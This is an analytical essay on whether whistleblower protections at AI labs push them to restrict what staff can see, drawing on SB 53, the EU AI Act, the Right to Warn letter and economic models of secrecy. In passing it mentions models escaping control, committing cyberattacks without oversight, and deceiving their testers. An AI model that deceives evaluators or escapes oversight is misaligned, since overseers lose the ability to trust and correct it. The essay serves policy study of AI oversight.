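# Do warning rights for employees lead AI labs to restrict what staff can see?

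## What warning rights protect and what labs can restrict

A warning right is a legal or contractual protection for an employee who reports a danger to someone outside the management chain. Such rights are recent at the companies that build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Staff began to demand them in public in 2024, California wrote one into law in 2025, and the European Union extended its existing whistleblower rules to AI in August 2026. One objection to these rights is that a company no longer allowed to punish an employee for reporting an alarming test result can easily arrange for fewer employees to see such results.

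The objection matters because people outside the labs learn of some dangers only from people inside. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, argue that often only those who helped to create a model have the information and expertise to identify its risks. Governments can also use audits and mandatory incident reports, but Bullock and Arnold expect employees to remain a key source however good those become. They draw a comparison with securities trading, a thoroughly regulated field in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission has still paid more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 whistleblowers since 2012. What employees can report depends on what they can see, and a hotline will produce no warning about a test unless someone willing to report it knows of it.

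### Reports to regulators, public statements and leaks

A protected disclosure is a report that the law shields from retaliation because its content, its recipient and the person making it all qualify. Suppose a member of a lab's safety team finds that a new model can plan a devastating cyberattack. If she tells California's Attorney General, the law may well protect her. If she sends the same test results to a newspaper, she has probably leaked them, even though the danger and her motives are the same. A leak is an unauthorized release of confidential information that no warning right covers.

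A public statement is a leak only if it reveals something confidential. An employee who criticizes her lab without doing so may still have broken a contract. In May 2024 news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing staff to sign nondisclosure and nondisparagement terms or lose equity they had already earned. According to Bullock and Arnold, the terms would have barred former employees from criticizing the company even on the basis of publicly known facts. OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce them. Lawyers for some current and former employees also wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission, arguing that the agreements broke securities law, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*.

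Revealing a trade secret can carry legal risk even in a confidential report. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a 2016 federal law gives immunity to someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law cannot count on that immunity.

A recent dispute shows how hard it can be to tell permitted disclosures from leaks. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. In a statement carried by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company attributed the dismissals to violations of its policies on sensitive information and denied that they were related to raising safety concerns. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3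 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that Korbak was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. If he is right, the contact was authorized and nobody leaked anything, but OpenAI's account implies that somebody may have. Neither account includes a report to a government authority of the kind that California's statute protects.

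### The Right to Warn letter

The best-known call for warning rights is Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues' *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an open letter published on June 4, 2024, a few weeks after the news about OpenAI's exit terms. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it, six of them anonymously. They argued that the labs hold much non-public information about the risks of their systems and have only weak duties to share it. They thought ordinary whistleblower law would not help much because it concerns illegal activity, and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

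The signatories called on the companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not enter into or enforce agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, and will not retaliate for such criticism by touching an employee's vested economic benefits.
2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous process through which current and former employees can reach the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise.
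3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let employees raise risk-related concerns with those same bodies and with the public, so long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not punish a current or former employee who, once other channels have failed, makes confidential information about risks public.

The fourth principle goes furthest, because it would protect releases that American law mostly treats as leaks. The signatories accepted that employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that they should first raise concerns through an adequate anonymous process once one exists. Until then, the signatories wanted employees to remain free to go to the public. A lab that adopted the principle could therefore limit its exposure by creating such a process or by reducing the amount of confidential information that any one employee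 could release. The letter contains no commitment about what employees may see.

### Who may tell whom what

Legislators have since taken up parts of this program. The four legal texts that matter most for lab employees differ on every element of a protected disclosure.

| Law | Status, December 2026 | Who may report | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (Labor Code section 1107.1) | In force since January 1, 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to act |
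| California Labor Code section 1102.5 | In force | Employees in California generally | A violation of any federal, state or local law or regulation | A government agency, or someone inside the company |
| EU AI Act with the Whistleblower Directive | Applicable to the AI Act since August 2, 2026 | Current and former workers, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | An infringement of the AI Act | The company, a competent authority and, on conditions, the public |
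| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Proposed | Current and former employees and independent contractors | A breach of federal law, a mishandled danger, or a security weakness | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or someone inside the company with authority |

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must take one of three forms: expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model's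 escape from control. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, gives the law's effective date as January 1, 2026.

The statute protects "covered employees", which it defines narrowly as people whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. It doesn't mention contractors or former staff. An engineer who comes across a frightening evaluation result while repairing a data pipeline probably isn't covered. Because the company assigns responsibilities, it also has some influence over who is covered.

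That engineer still has section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower statute, which SB 53 expressly leaves intact. It protects only reports of lawbreaking, but SB 53 made a good deal of risky conduct illegal. A large developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and no frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An employee outside the safety team who learns that her lab has ignored its own framework can therefore report it as a violation of law, which she could not have done before 2026.

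Large developers must also run an internal channel that covered employees can use anonymously if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a catastrophic danger or that it has broken the transparency rules. The company must update the person who made the report each month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. This only partly meets the second principle of the Right to Warn letter, because the internal process leads to the company's own leadership and the separate route to the Attorney General does not extend to an independent expert organization.

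An employee who claims retaliation must show that the protected report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Courts can order temporary relief while the case runs. The statute also keeps protected reports fairly private by exempting them from California's public records law and requiring state officials to weigh the risk to trade secrets before they pass a report on. For a lab worried about competitors, a report to the Attorney General is therefore a much smaller threat than a leak.

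In Europe, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to infringements of the Act, and under the Act's own timetable it has done so since August 2, 2026. The Directive covers many more people than SB 53, including the staff of contractors and suppliers. It also goes further by protecting some public disclosures. These must come from people who have already reported to an authority and seen no appropriate action within the time limit, usually three months, or who have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may present an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. This protection is close to the letter's fourth principle. The Directive is stricter than SB 53 about what people can report, since it does not cover dangers that break no rule. But many dangers fall under the AI Act's requirement that providers of the most powerful general-purpose models assess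 and mitigate systemic risks. Member states apply the Directive through their own statutes, and it is far from clear how much those would help an engineer employed in California.

The federal bill has not become law. Senator Chuck Grassley and five co-sponsors from both parties introduced it in May 2025, with a companion bill in the House. The House text, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would let an employee who suffered retaliation recover her job and twice her lost pay, and no contract could waive those rights. Bullock and Arnold conclude that the bill would probably not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups.

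Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but point to several gaps, two of which bear on access. First, the bill protects a report of danger only where the company has failed "to appropriately respond", so an employee would need evidence both of the danger and of what management did about it. Gitau and colleagues object to this as a double burden of proof. It would be hardest on an employee who could see a test result but not the decisions that followed. The second gap concerns outside evaluators who test a lab's models under an agreement between the lab and their own employer. On the bill's plain wording, the lab is not their employer, so they have no protection against it. The same gap could affect an embedded evaluator, an outside safety assessor who works inside a lab with access close to an employee's.

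### Would federal preemption remove the state protections?

Congress could override California's protections. SB 53 gives way by its own terms to any federal law that preempts it, and the Trump administration has pressed for such a law. The Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reported that a White House framework in March 2026 asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, while letting them enforce some general laws against developers. Congress has not yet passed such a law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main attempts to override state AI laws up to late November as an executive order, the March framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement.

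Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a House discussion draft from June 2026, would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The draft also contained a section that would have given AI whistleblowers federal protection against retaliation.

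The narrower FRONTIER Act followed in July. According to Broadband Breakfast, its section 9(b) would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, but would preserve generally applicable law. If that description is accurate, section 1102.5 would survive as general law. There would also be a good argument that SB 53's whistleblower chapter survives, because whistleblower protection is not one of the three subjects.

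The indirect effect could be larger. If a federal act displaced SB 53's transparency rules, employees could no longer report breaches of those rules as violations of state law. Covered employees could still report a catastrophic danger. Other employees would have only section 1102.5, and much less to report under it, unless they could report violations of the federal duties that replaced California's.

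This version may never reach a vote, and the California protections stand for now. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no action since the bill was introduced and referred to committee on the same day, and the bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027. On November 19, Representative Lori Trahan, one of the two lead sponsors, published an outline that would let state laws stand if they are more protective than the federal one. The full text had not been released by the end of that month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November, which makes this softer version more likely.

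### What labs can restrict

None of these laws gives an employee a right to see anything. SB 53 forbids a rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from disclosing information to the listed recipients. Denying her access to an evaluation report limits what she knows, but it does not prevent her from disclosing what she does know. A lawyer might argue that a restriction adopted expressly to stop reports is a forbidden policy, but the statute contains no test for telling such a restriction from ordinary security. The statute also gives labs a reason to adopt some security against their own staff, because the published framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model, from transfer by "internal or external parties".

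The broadest restriction in the debate is compartmentalization, which limits each employee to the information needed for their own work. A lab can do this project by project, as in OpenAI's reported practice of information tenting, where only staff admitted to a project may see or discuss it. It can also leave projects open and restrict only the sensitive results, for instance by sending the findings of a dangerous-capability test to a few managers instead of the whole research staff. A less obvious effect of closing chat channels and code repositories is that engineers are less likely to come across a problem in another team's work that nobody decided to show them.

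Staff vetting and device checks are a separate category. Vetting affects who gets access in the first place, while monitoring and device checks help a company trace information that has already left. Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information* reported that by mid-January 2024 OpenAI was advertising for an "insider risk investigator" to analyze anomalous activity. Before the dismissals of October 2026, the company's security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, according to the Wall Street Journal's account as relayed in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The company was investigating a suspected leak. Such a phone check doesn't change anyone's access, though it may well make people more careful about whom they talk to.

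### The causal chain

The objection to warning rights is that they lead to fewer warnings reaching anyone outside the company. The argument is that a warning right makes employees more likely to report and makes retaliation more expensive, so the company expects warnings to do it more harm and responds by narrowing access to information. This would shrink the informed pool, meaning the employees who know enough about a given danger to report it.

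Warning rights may not lead a lab to restrict access, and restrictions may not keep employees from learning about dangers. A lab may regard a confidential report to a regulator as a minor problem. It may narrow access for other reasons, such as preventing theft by competitors or foreign states, and a restriction that follows a leak is weak evidence of how labs respond to protected disclosures. If a lab restricts access to model designs but not to safety results, employees will know less about the technology but about as much as before about its dangers.

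Even if the first three steps hold, the last may not. The chance of a warning depends on how many employees know about the danger and how likely each of them is to report it. A warning right is meant to increase that likelihood. If it doubled the likelihood and the company responded by cutting the number of informed employees by a tenth, overseers would still hear more than before. The objection succeeds only if the loss of informed employees outweighs the increased likelihood that those who remain informed will report.

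The chain differs from a chilling effect, in which fear of punishment makes employees less willing to warn but their access stays the same. Both end in silence, but they call for different remedies. Protection against retaliation addresses fear directly but does nothing for an employee who never learned of the danger. Under SB 53, a judge deciding whether to grant temporary relief must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees, but no provision requires the judge to consider whether the company has cut their access. According to Scripps News, the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed feared that the way the company had communicated about their dismissals had damaged a culture of speaking freely about safety. That claim is about willingness, and it could be true even if every remaining employee can see what they saw before.

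## The case that warning rights make labs close up

Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher who later headed mission alignment there, put this case to the signatories of the Right to Warn letter soon after they published it in June 2024. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter issue *OpenAI #8* quotes his thread at length. Achiam wrote that whistleblower protections have to exist in some form, and he thought public discussion of the risks critically important. Mowshowitz's post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* also lists him among the lab staff who called in July 2026 for the means to pace frontier development. In his thread, he was in effect objecting to the Right to Warn letter's fourth principle, which would protect employees who make confidential information public once other channels have failed.

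### Achiam's objection

Achiam thought some of the information was itself hazardous. He wrote that disclosing a frontier lab's secrets "can be outright dangerous", even when the person means well. For example, if an employee wants to prove that a model can help someone make a virus more transmissible, the most convincing proof is a transcript of the model doing it, which is also a set of instructions. The AI company Conjecture has the same worry, and its *Internal Infohazard Policy* calls internal rules against leaking dangerous information essential.

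Achiam also claimed that the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose information at their own discretion. That overstates it, because the signatories agreed to try an adequate anonymous process first. Mowshowitz also rejected the phrase, though he thought the fourth principle went too far. But the letter doesn't specify who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed, so in practice the employee who wants to disclose would decide. Achiam would have accepted a narrower request that staff be free to discuss risk without revealing confidential material.

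Achiam wrote in the thread that lab staff had always been free to worry about AI in public, with the support of lab leaders, on the single condition that nobody shared confidential information. (Mowshowitz doubted that there was only one condition.) Achiam called this arrangement a "delicate and important trust equilibrium" and thought the letter would upset it. He predicted that employees would struggle to get into product meetings if they had announced that they would scuttle a launch, or disparage it afterwards, whenever they felt morally obliged to ("Good luck getting product staff to add you to meetings").

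Achiam's prediction is much narrower than the claim that warning rights make labs close up. He expects colleagues on product teams to withhold invitations and frank conversation. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Achiam doesn't predict that management will restrict access to evaluation results, incident records or model designs, and he doesn't estimate how many people would lose access or for how long. His prediction also doesn't depend on leaks, because he expects product staff to avoid even an employee who blocks a launch from the inside or criticizes it later using only public facts.

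He also has in mind someone who advertises her intentions. Colleagues learn something about a person from her signature on an open letter, but nothing from a statute that protects everyone in her job.

### From trust to closed doors

Extending Achiam's remark to a general claim about warning rights requires some added steps. The first is that managers choose to give staff wide access inside a lab. They let people read each other's results because it speeds up research and improves decisions, and they are free to change their minds.

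A lab risks little by being open with staff who keep confidences. According to Conjecture, two parties can speak more freely when both acknowledge what they may share and with whom, but for now this trust "relies mostly on" the consequences for anyone who leaks. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and founded METR, gave a former employee's view of this trust in a comment that Mowshowitz reprinted. She had signed one of OpenAI's exit agreements, and thought it had probably influenced her mainly because she wanted to be known for keeping her agreements, so that labs could trust her with confidential information.

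Barnes also listed informal powers that labs have over critics. Labs can, for example, be a little less keen to collaborate with a critic, or enforce confidentiality policies more strictly on a critic than on other people. A lab can do either without dismissing anyone, and an employee would struggle to prove in court that it was retaliation.

A right to disclose on one's own judgment makes it riskier for a lab to share information with its staff. Suppose a manager is deciding whether to invite one more person to a meeting about a worrying test result, and that, to use invented figures, disclosure would delay a launch and cost the company $100 million. If the chance that this person discloses is 0.1%, inviting her has an expected cost of $100,000. If a warning right raises the chance to 0.5%, the expected cost is $500,000, and a manager who cares only about the company's profits will leave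 her out unless her presence is worth more than that. A confidential report to a regulator would probably cost a lab much less than a newspaper story, but either can delay a launch, so a product manager may not care much which one her colleague would choose.

Safety staff would lose access first. They are the most likely to notice a danger and probably the most likely to feel obliged to report it. A product team can also meet without a safety researcher more easily than without the engineer who built the feature. SB 53 may make this worse, because a manager who wanted to avoid employees covered by the law would know roughly which team to exclude.

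If managers behave this way, they would first take access away from the employees they trust least to stay quiet. Those would be the employees most willing to give a warning, so the chance of a warning would fall faster than the number of informed employees.

Exclusion could also begin before anyone is hired. Mowshowitz raised the possibility that nobody will employ safety people who say they would act on their concerns, though he noted that the same argument could be made against any attempt by safety staff to enforce anything. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) describes how, after idealistic employees speak out, a company can dissolve their team in a reorganization and declare its work everyone's responsibility. This is a journalist's generalization about people who talk to reporters or sign open letters, not about those who make protected disclosures.

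### Models of organizations that fear disclosure

Economists have studied a similar problem in price-fixing. In *The impact of leniency and whistle-blowing programs on cartels*, Aubert, Rey and Kovacic (2006) ask what happens when an antitrust authority pays individual employees to report a cartel. In their model, two firms compete in the same market every period. To fix prices they must communicate, which leaves hard evidence that lasts for one period. The authority audits at random and fines the firms it catches, but this alone doesn't deter them.

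Each firm also needs n employees who know about the cartel. In the simplest version, these employees stay for one period and the authority can protect them from retaliation. If the authority offers a bounty B for reporting, the firm has to pay each of them B to keep quiet, even if only the first to report would receive the bounty. This costs the firm nB per period.

A cartel survives only if neither firm wants to cheat by secretly undercutting the other. Write C for a firm's profit when both compete, M for its profit when both collude, D for its profit when it cheats, and f for the expected fine. Let k be the value of all future periods relative to a single one. When firms get no leniency for reporting themselves, the cartel holds as long as

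D − M ≤ k × (M − f − nB − C).

The left side is the one-time gain from cheating, and the right side is what the firm loses once the cartel ends and both firms compete.

An invented example shows why n matters. Suppose competing earns each firm $10 million per period, colluding earns $20 million before an expected fine of $2 million, cheating earns $28 million, and k is 4. Without a bounty, a firm gains $8 million by cheating and loses $32 million later, so the cartel holds. With a bounty of $500,000 and 12 informed employees, the firm pays them $6 million per period to stay silent, which reduces the later loss to $8 million. The cartel only just holds at that point, and it collapses if there are 13 informed employees.

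Aubert and colleagues remark that a firm may prefer restricting the flow of information to bribing additional employees, even if that lowers productivity, but they don't model this choice. They model turnover instead. A colluding firm may keep informed employees it would otherwise replace, because it would have to buy their successors' silence too. It keeps them when that silence would cost more than the present value of the extra profit from replacing them. This happens only when the gains from replacement are moderate, and the prospect of giving up those gains can deter a firm from colluding at all. The paper's suggestion that whistleblower rewards lead firms to inform fewer employees is therefore plausible, but the paper doesn't prove it.

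In an aside closer to the situation at AI labs, the same paper by Aubert and colleagues would bar lawyers and the internal ombudsmen who run compliance programs from receiving bounties. They learn about violations through a position of trust, and a firm would find it much harder to get legal advice or run a compliance program if they could report for money. Achiam has more or less the same worry about safety staff. With SB 53, California's legislators instead chose to protect safety staff who report, although the statute pays no bounty.

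They also concede that innocent firms may suffer, because employees may spend working hours looking for evidence and suspicion can damage cooperation. However, they show that if employees can infer collusion from a firm's behavior, a guilty firm may invest as a competitive one would to avoid prompting them to investigate. A lab might avoid sudden secrecy for the same reason, since restricting access to files can make employees curious about them.

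*Trade Secrets and Information Sharing* (Rønde, 2001) treats the number of informed employees as the firm's choice, but the danger it considers is that a competitor will hire them. When the law protects trade secrets weakly, a firm may do best to share them with fewer employees, even though it then produces less efficiently. The benefit is greatest if the loss of efficiency is small and competition is neither very tough nor very weak. Rønde also finds that giving employees different pieces of information is more profitable than giving some employees more than others.

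That last result should worry anyone who relies on insiders for warnings, because in a lab organized this way each team would have only a fragment, and perhaps nobody below top management could see that the fragments add up to a danger. But labs have this reason to restrict information with or without warning rights. California law voids most noncompete agreements, so a researcher can take what she knows from one lab to another. A warning right adds to the problem only if reports reach competitors, which SB 53's confidentiality rules make less likely.

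A company can also keep its employees uninformed by not finding things out. If it is liable for what its staff have done, an internal investigation may hurt it by producing evidence for the prosecutor. Jennifer Arlen, a law professor at New York University, raised this problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). A lab might similarly decide not to run a dangerous-capability test because the result could reach the Attorney General. In one respect this would be worse than compartmentalization, since management would not know about the danger either.

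Despite the problem, Arlen strongly favors keeping liability, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*, and thinks prosecutors can deter corporate crime under existing law if they use their discretion well. Someone who accepts that warning rights discourage testing could likewise conclude that labs need a duty to test.

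Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, argued in a 2006 essay that leaks force secretive organizations to communicate less internally, and that they work worse as a result. Achiam makes much the same prediction about how people react to disclosure, but regrets the effect that Assange welcomed. Assange was writing about leaks, however, and his reasoning applies poorly to a confidential report that a regulator keeps to itself. It is also unclear whether the public gains when an AI lab communicates badly. The lab might build dangerous models more slowly, but it might also be slower to notice that they are dangerous.

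### Where a lab differs from a cartel

A company in a cartel can hide the crime from most of its staff, who can make vitamins, for example, without knowing that the price is fixed. An AI lab, however, needs hundreds of people to share results in order to build its product. By Rønde's reasoning, a firm benefits most from restricting information where doing so reduces efficiency only a little, and restricting access to training methods and model designs reduces it a lot. It would be surprising if a lab gave up that much speed merely to avoid an occasional report to the Attorney General.

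A lab loses little in the short run by restricting access to safety findings, which are the kind of information an employee would warn about. An engineer can make training faster without knowing how the model did on a bioweapons test, so the lab can send the result to five managers instead of the whole research staff.

Even here, secrecy makes a problem harder to fix, because the people who have to fix it must know about it. How much this discourages secrecy depends on the danger. A model that deceives its testers will probably deceive customers too, so the lab has commercial reasons to put many people on the problem. It may have less commercial reason to do so for a model that gives excellent advice on making nerve agents, since that model may otherwise be a good product. The cartel comparison seems to fit this second kind of danger best, though this is very tentative because there is so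 little evidence.

The employees' motives also differ. In the cartel model they report for money, and SB 53 offers none. A purely self-interested lab employee would stay silent with or without the statute, and the lab would have no reason to hide anything from her. The argument therefore depends on employees reporting out of conscience. Protection from retaliation makes reporting more attractive to them, and Aubert and colleagues allow for this by reading B as the bounty minus the expected cost of retaliation. However, a cartel can pay for silence, whereas SB 53 forbids a lab to secure it from covered employees by contract, which gives the lab more reason to limit what people know.

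Exposure also harms a lab less than it harms a cartel. A cartel loses its illegal profits once the authority has the evidence, while a lab that has to explain a test result to the Attorney General will usually keep its model and its business. Achiam was arguing against public release of confidential information, which could harm a lab far more. Mowshowitz, who shared much of his concern, wanted a regulator that could receive such information in confidence. Their argument is strong against the letter's fourth principle but considerably weaker against the reporting right California enacted.

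Finally, a firm that finds it too expensive to keep people quiet can stop fixing prices, which Aubert and colleagues count as the main benefit of paying informants. Similarly, a lab that expects an employee to report a dangerous test result can keep the result from her, but it can also delay the launch and fix the model, which leaves her much less to report.

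## The case that warning rights leave access unchanged or widen it

There are two arguments that warning rights don't reduce access. One is that labs restrict information mainly to keep it from spies and competitors, so a modest legal protection for warnings would leave access roughly unchanged. The other is that employees who trust a regulator or their board to act on a warning are less likely to go to the press, which gives managers less reason to hide things from them and could widen access.

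### Spies and competitors

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* set out the security case for restricting access. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model at once, without doing any of the research. RAND warned that if AI improved quickly, adequate protection would take much more investment than labs were on course to make. The steps it urged labs to take right away included setting up insider-threat programs and reducing the number of people authorized to access weights. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reported that OpenAI was already advertising "insider threat safeguards" in October 2023, months before the Right to Warn letter.

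Restricting access to a model's weights does little to prevent warnings, because employees learn that a model is dangerous by reading test reports or using the model. They can do both without being able to copy the weights.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the 2024 framework to the techniques and know-how that labs use to build models, which are much closer than weights to what employees know. A lab can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but its techniques are spread across code, documents, chat channels and people's heads, and a researcher can give some of them away in a short conversation. The report draws on consultations with 20 experts and catalogs 44 ways to steal such knowledge. The experts worried most about human methods, including bribery, planted job candidates and casual talk at conferences. The report therefore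 makes compartmentalization its central principle.

It describes five levels of security and illustrates them with an invented researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and wants to know how the data affects the efficiency of another team's training recipe. With no restrictions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, her manager asks the other team's lead, who sends a summary. At level 3, the recipe belongs to a compartment with its own codeword and nondisclosure agreement, and a monitoring system logs the summary and raises an alert. At level 5, Dr. Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe, and her request goes through administrators who aren't cleared to see technical content.

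Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that this recipe is worth hundreds of millions of dollars in saved computing. Losing it seems far worse for a lab than an occasional confidential report to California's Attorney General. A lab that fears foreign intelligence services would compartmentalize access to it even if no employee had ever asked for warning rights.

The same researchers also list whistleblower protection as a security measure, at level 2 with need-to-know sharing, because theft is harder when staff can report security problems and abuses by insiders without fear of reprisal. They mean reports about security, which are narrower than warnings about dangerous models. But according to Bullock and Arnold, the proposed federal bill would also protect some security reports, including those about vulnerabilities that could let foreign countries steal weights or algorithmic secrets.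 Security chiefs therefore have some reason to welcome warning rights.

### A light burden on labs

Bullock and Arnold also call whistleblower protections "minimally burdensome". A law like the federal bill doesn't prescribe safety practices, add procedures or stop a company from releasing a product. To comply, a company only has to refrain from retaliating against people who lawfully disclose wrongdoing. They think this is highly unlikely to hinder innovation significantly. They accept that a broader law could let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors, and they approve of the bill's limits on who may receive a report of danger.

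This argument covers only what a lab must do to comply. The objection to warning rights is that a lab may choose to restrict access afterwards, because even a law that is very easy to obey can make managers nervous about what an employee might report. Answering that objection also requires showing that labs expect few damaging reports.

The companies' behavior offers a little evidence. Transformer's late 2025 article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that AI companies broadly opposed SB 1047, an earlier California bill with wider whistleblower protections, which the governor vetoed. Anthropic eventually backed that bill but criticized its whistleblower provisions. Anthropic also supported SB 53, and no individual AI company openly opposed it, although some trade groups did. SB 53 defines employees more narrowly and sets a higher threshold for what they may report.

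Labs would probably have fought SB 53 harder if they had expected it to produce many damaging disclosures. However, a lab might also tolerate a whistleblower law because it knows it can limit what the covered employees see, so the lack of opposition is consistent with either explanation.

### How far other causes go

The argument about spies shows that warning rights are unlikely to be the main cause of secrecy at labs, but they could still have some effect. A company that already has several good reasons to restrict access can respond to another by restricting it further, unless access is already fully restricted. Most labs could probably restrict access a good deal more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that frontier developers may already have many of the measures at the two lowest levels, where compartmentalization is at most an informal habit.

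The security case is also strongest for information that has little to do with warnings. A competitor would pay much more for a training recipe than for the news that a model lied to its testers, which an employee might well want to report. Fear of theft therefore explains secrecy about designs better than secrecy about safety findings, though the two kinds of information overlap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that even the lowest level of security include nondisclosure agreements covering "closely related design and evaluation artifacts", and they suggest that a lab might keep techniques specific to dangerous capabilities in a separate compartment. But the risk of spying is a weaker reason to restrict an ordinary report that a model failed a safety test, and a manager's worry about a warning could be the deciding factor.

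Existing compartments might even strengthen a warning right's effect on access. Once a lab has authorization lists and codewords, leaving one more person off a list takes almost no effort, and the manager can always cite need-to-know.

Labs also do not always see spies and whistleblowers as separate threats. In the RAND framework, any insider who passes protected knowledge to an unauthorized party counts as an attacker, whatever the motive. An employee who leaks to a newspaper out of conscience is in the same category as one who sells to a competitor. Controls meant for one will also affect the other, and it is difficult to tell afterwards which one a lab had in mind when it introduced a restriction.

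### What secrecy costs a lab

Secrecy also slows research, which limits how far a lab will restrict access to avoid warnings. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe even need-to-know sharing as a departure from the open culture at many organizations. They expect level 3 to constrain work noticeably and levels 4 and 5 to fundamentally change how a company operates. Researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas, and strict compartments make that hard. The experts they consulted mostly agreed about these drawbacks but disagreed about whether the added security was worth them.

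Restricting what staff can see can also make recruitment harder. Labs hire many researchers from universities, where people are used to discussing results freely and building a reputation on them. Someone with several job offers may avoid a lab where she can't find out what other teams are doing. This probably matters most for safety researchers, who couldn't do much of their job at a lab that hid its alarming results from them.

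Labs that hide information from staff risk slowing their own research. That risk deters them much more from hiding model designs than from hiding safety findings, which most engineers don't need. The risk of losing recruits could deter both, but only if candidates can tell from outside which labs hide their results from staff.

### Could a trusted channel replace leaks?

The second argument is that good reporting channels could protect companies from the harm of leaks. Transformer suggests that these channels could work as a "pressure valve", dealing with problems early and reducing the risk that people take "their fears, and their documents, elsewhere". The article also reports that executives fear protections will make their companies unmanageable or let staff release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. The second fear is close to Achiam's. Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblower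 Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, told Transformer that published policies make employees aware of internal options before they consider going to regulators or the media.

To get from fewer leaks to wider access, one has to assume that managers weigh the risk of informing each employee. Let p be the chance that an informed employee leaks, q the chance that she reports to a regulator, and L and R what each would cost the lab. Informing one more person then has an expected cost of

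pL + qR.

A warning right raises q. If it also leads some would-be leakers to choose the regulator instead, p falls. The expected cost of informing people goes down when

(fall in p) × L > (rise in q) × R.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a leak costs the lab $100 million and a confidential report costs it $10 million. Before the law, informing one more employee carries a 0.2% chance of a leak and a 0.1% chance of a report, for an expected cost of $210,000. The law then raises the chance of a report to 0.5% and lowers the chance of a leak to 0.15%. The expected cost falls to $200,000, even though reports are five times as likely. Given that rise in reports, the expected cost falls as long as the law prevents more than a fifth of leaks.

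The argument fails if a report harms the lab as much as a leak. The chance of a leak would then have to fall by more than 0.4 percentage points, which is impossible because it was only 0.2% to begin with. The argument therefore depends on how much worse a leak is for the lab than a report. A leak of a training recipe is far worse, because competitors would see it in the press. The difference could be small for a dangerous test result that would delay a launch whoever learned of it.

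### The policies of OpenAI and Anthropic

A reporting channel can replace leaks only if employees trust it. In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier lab to publish its whistleblowing policy, which it expanded from three pages to thirteen in January 2026. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) encourages staff to raise concerns internally but says they are always free to report to an outside authority without notifying the company, for example through the California Attorney General's hotline. It also lists media leaks as misconduct, so it distinguishes reports from leaks in nearly the same way as the law.

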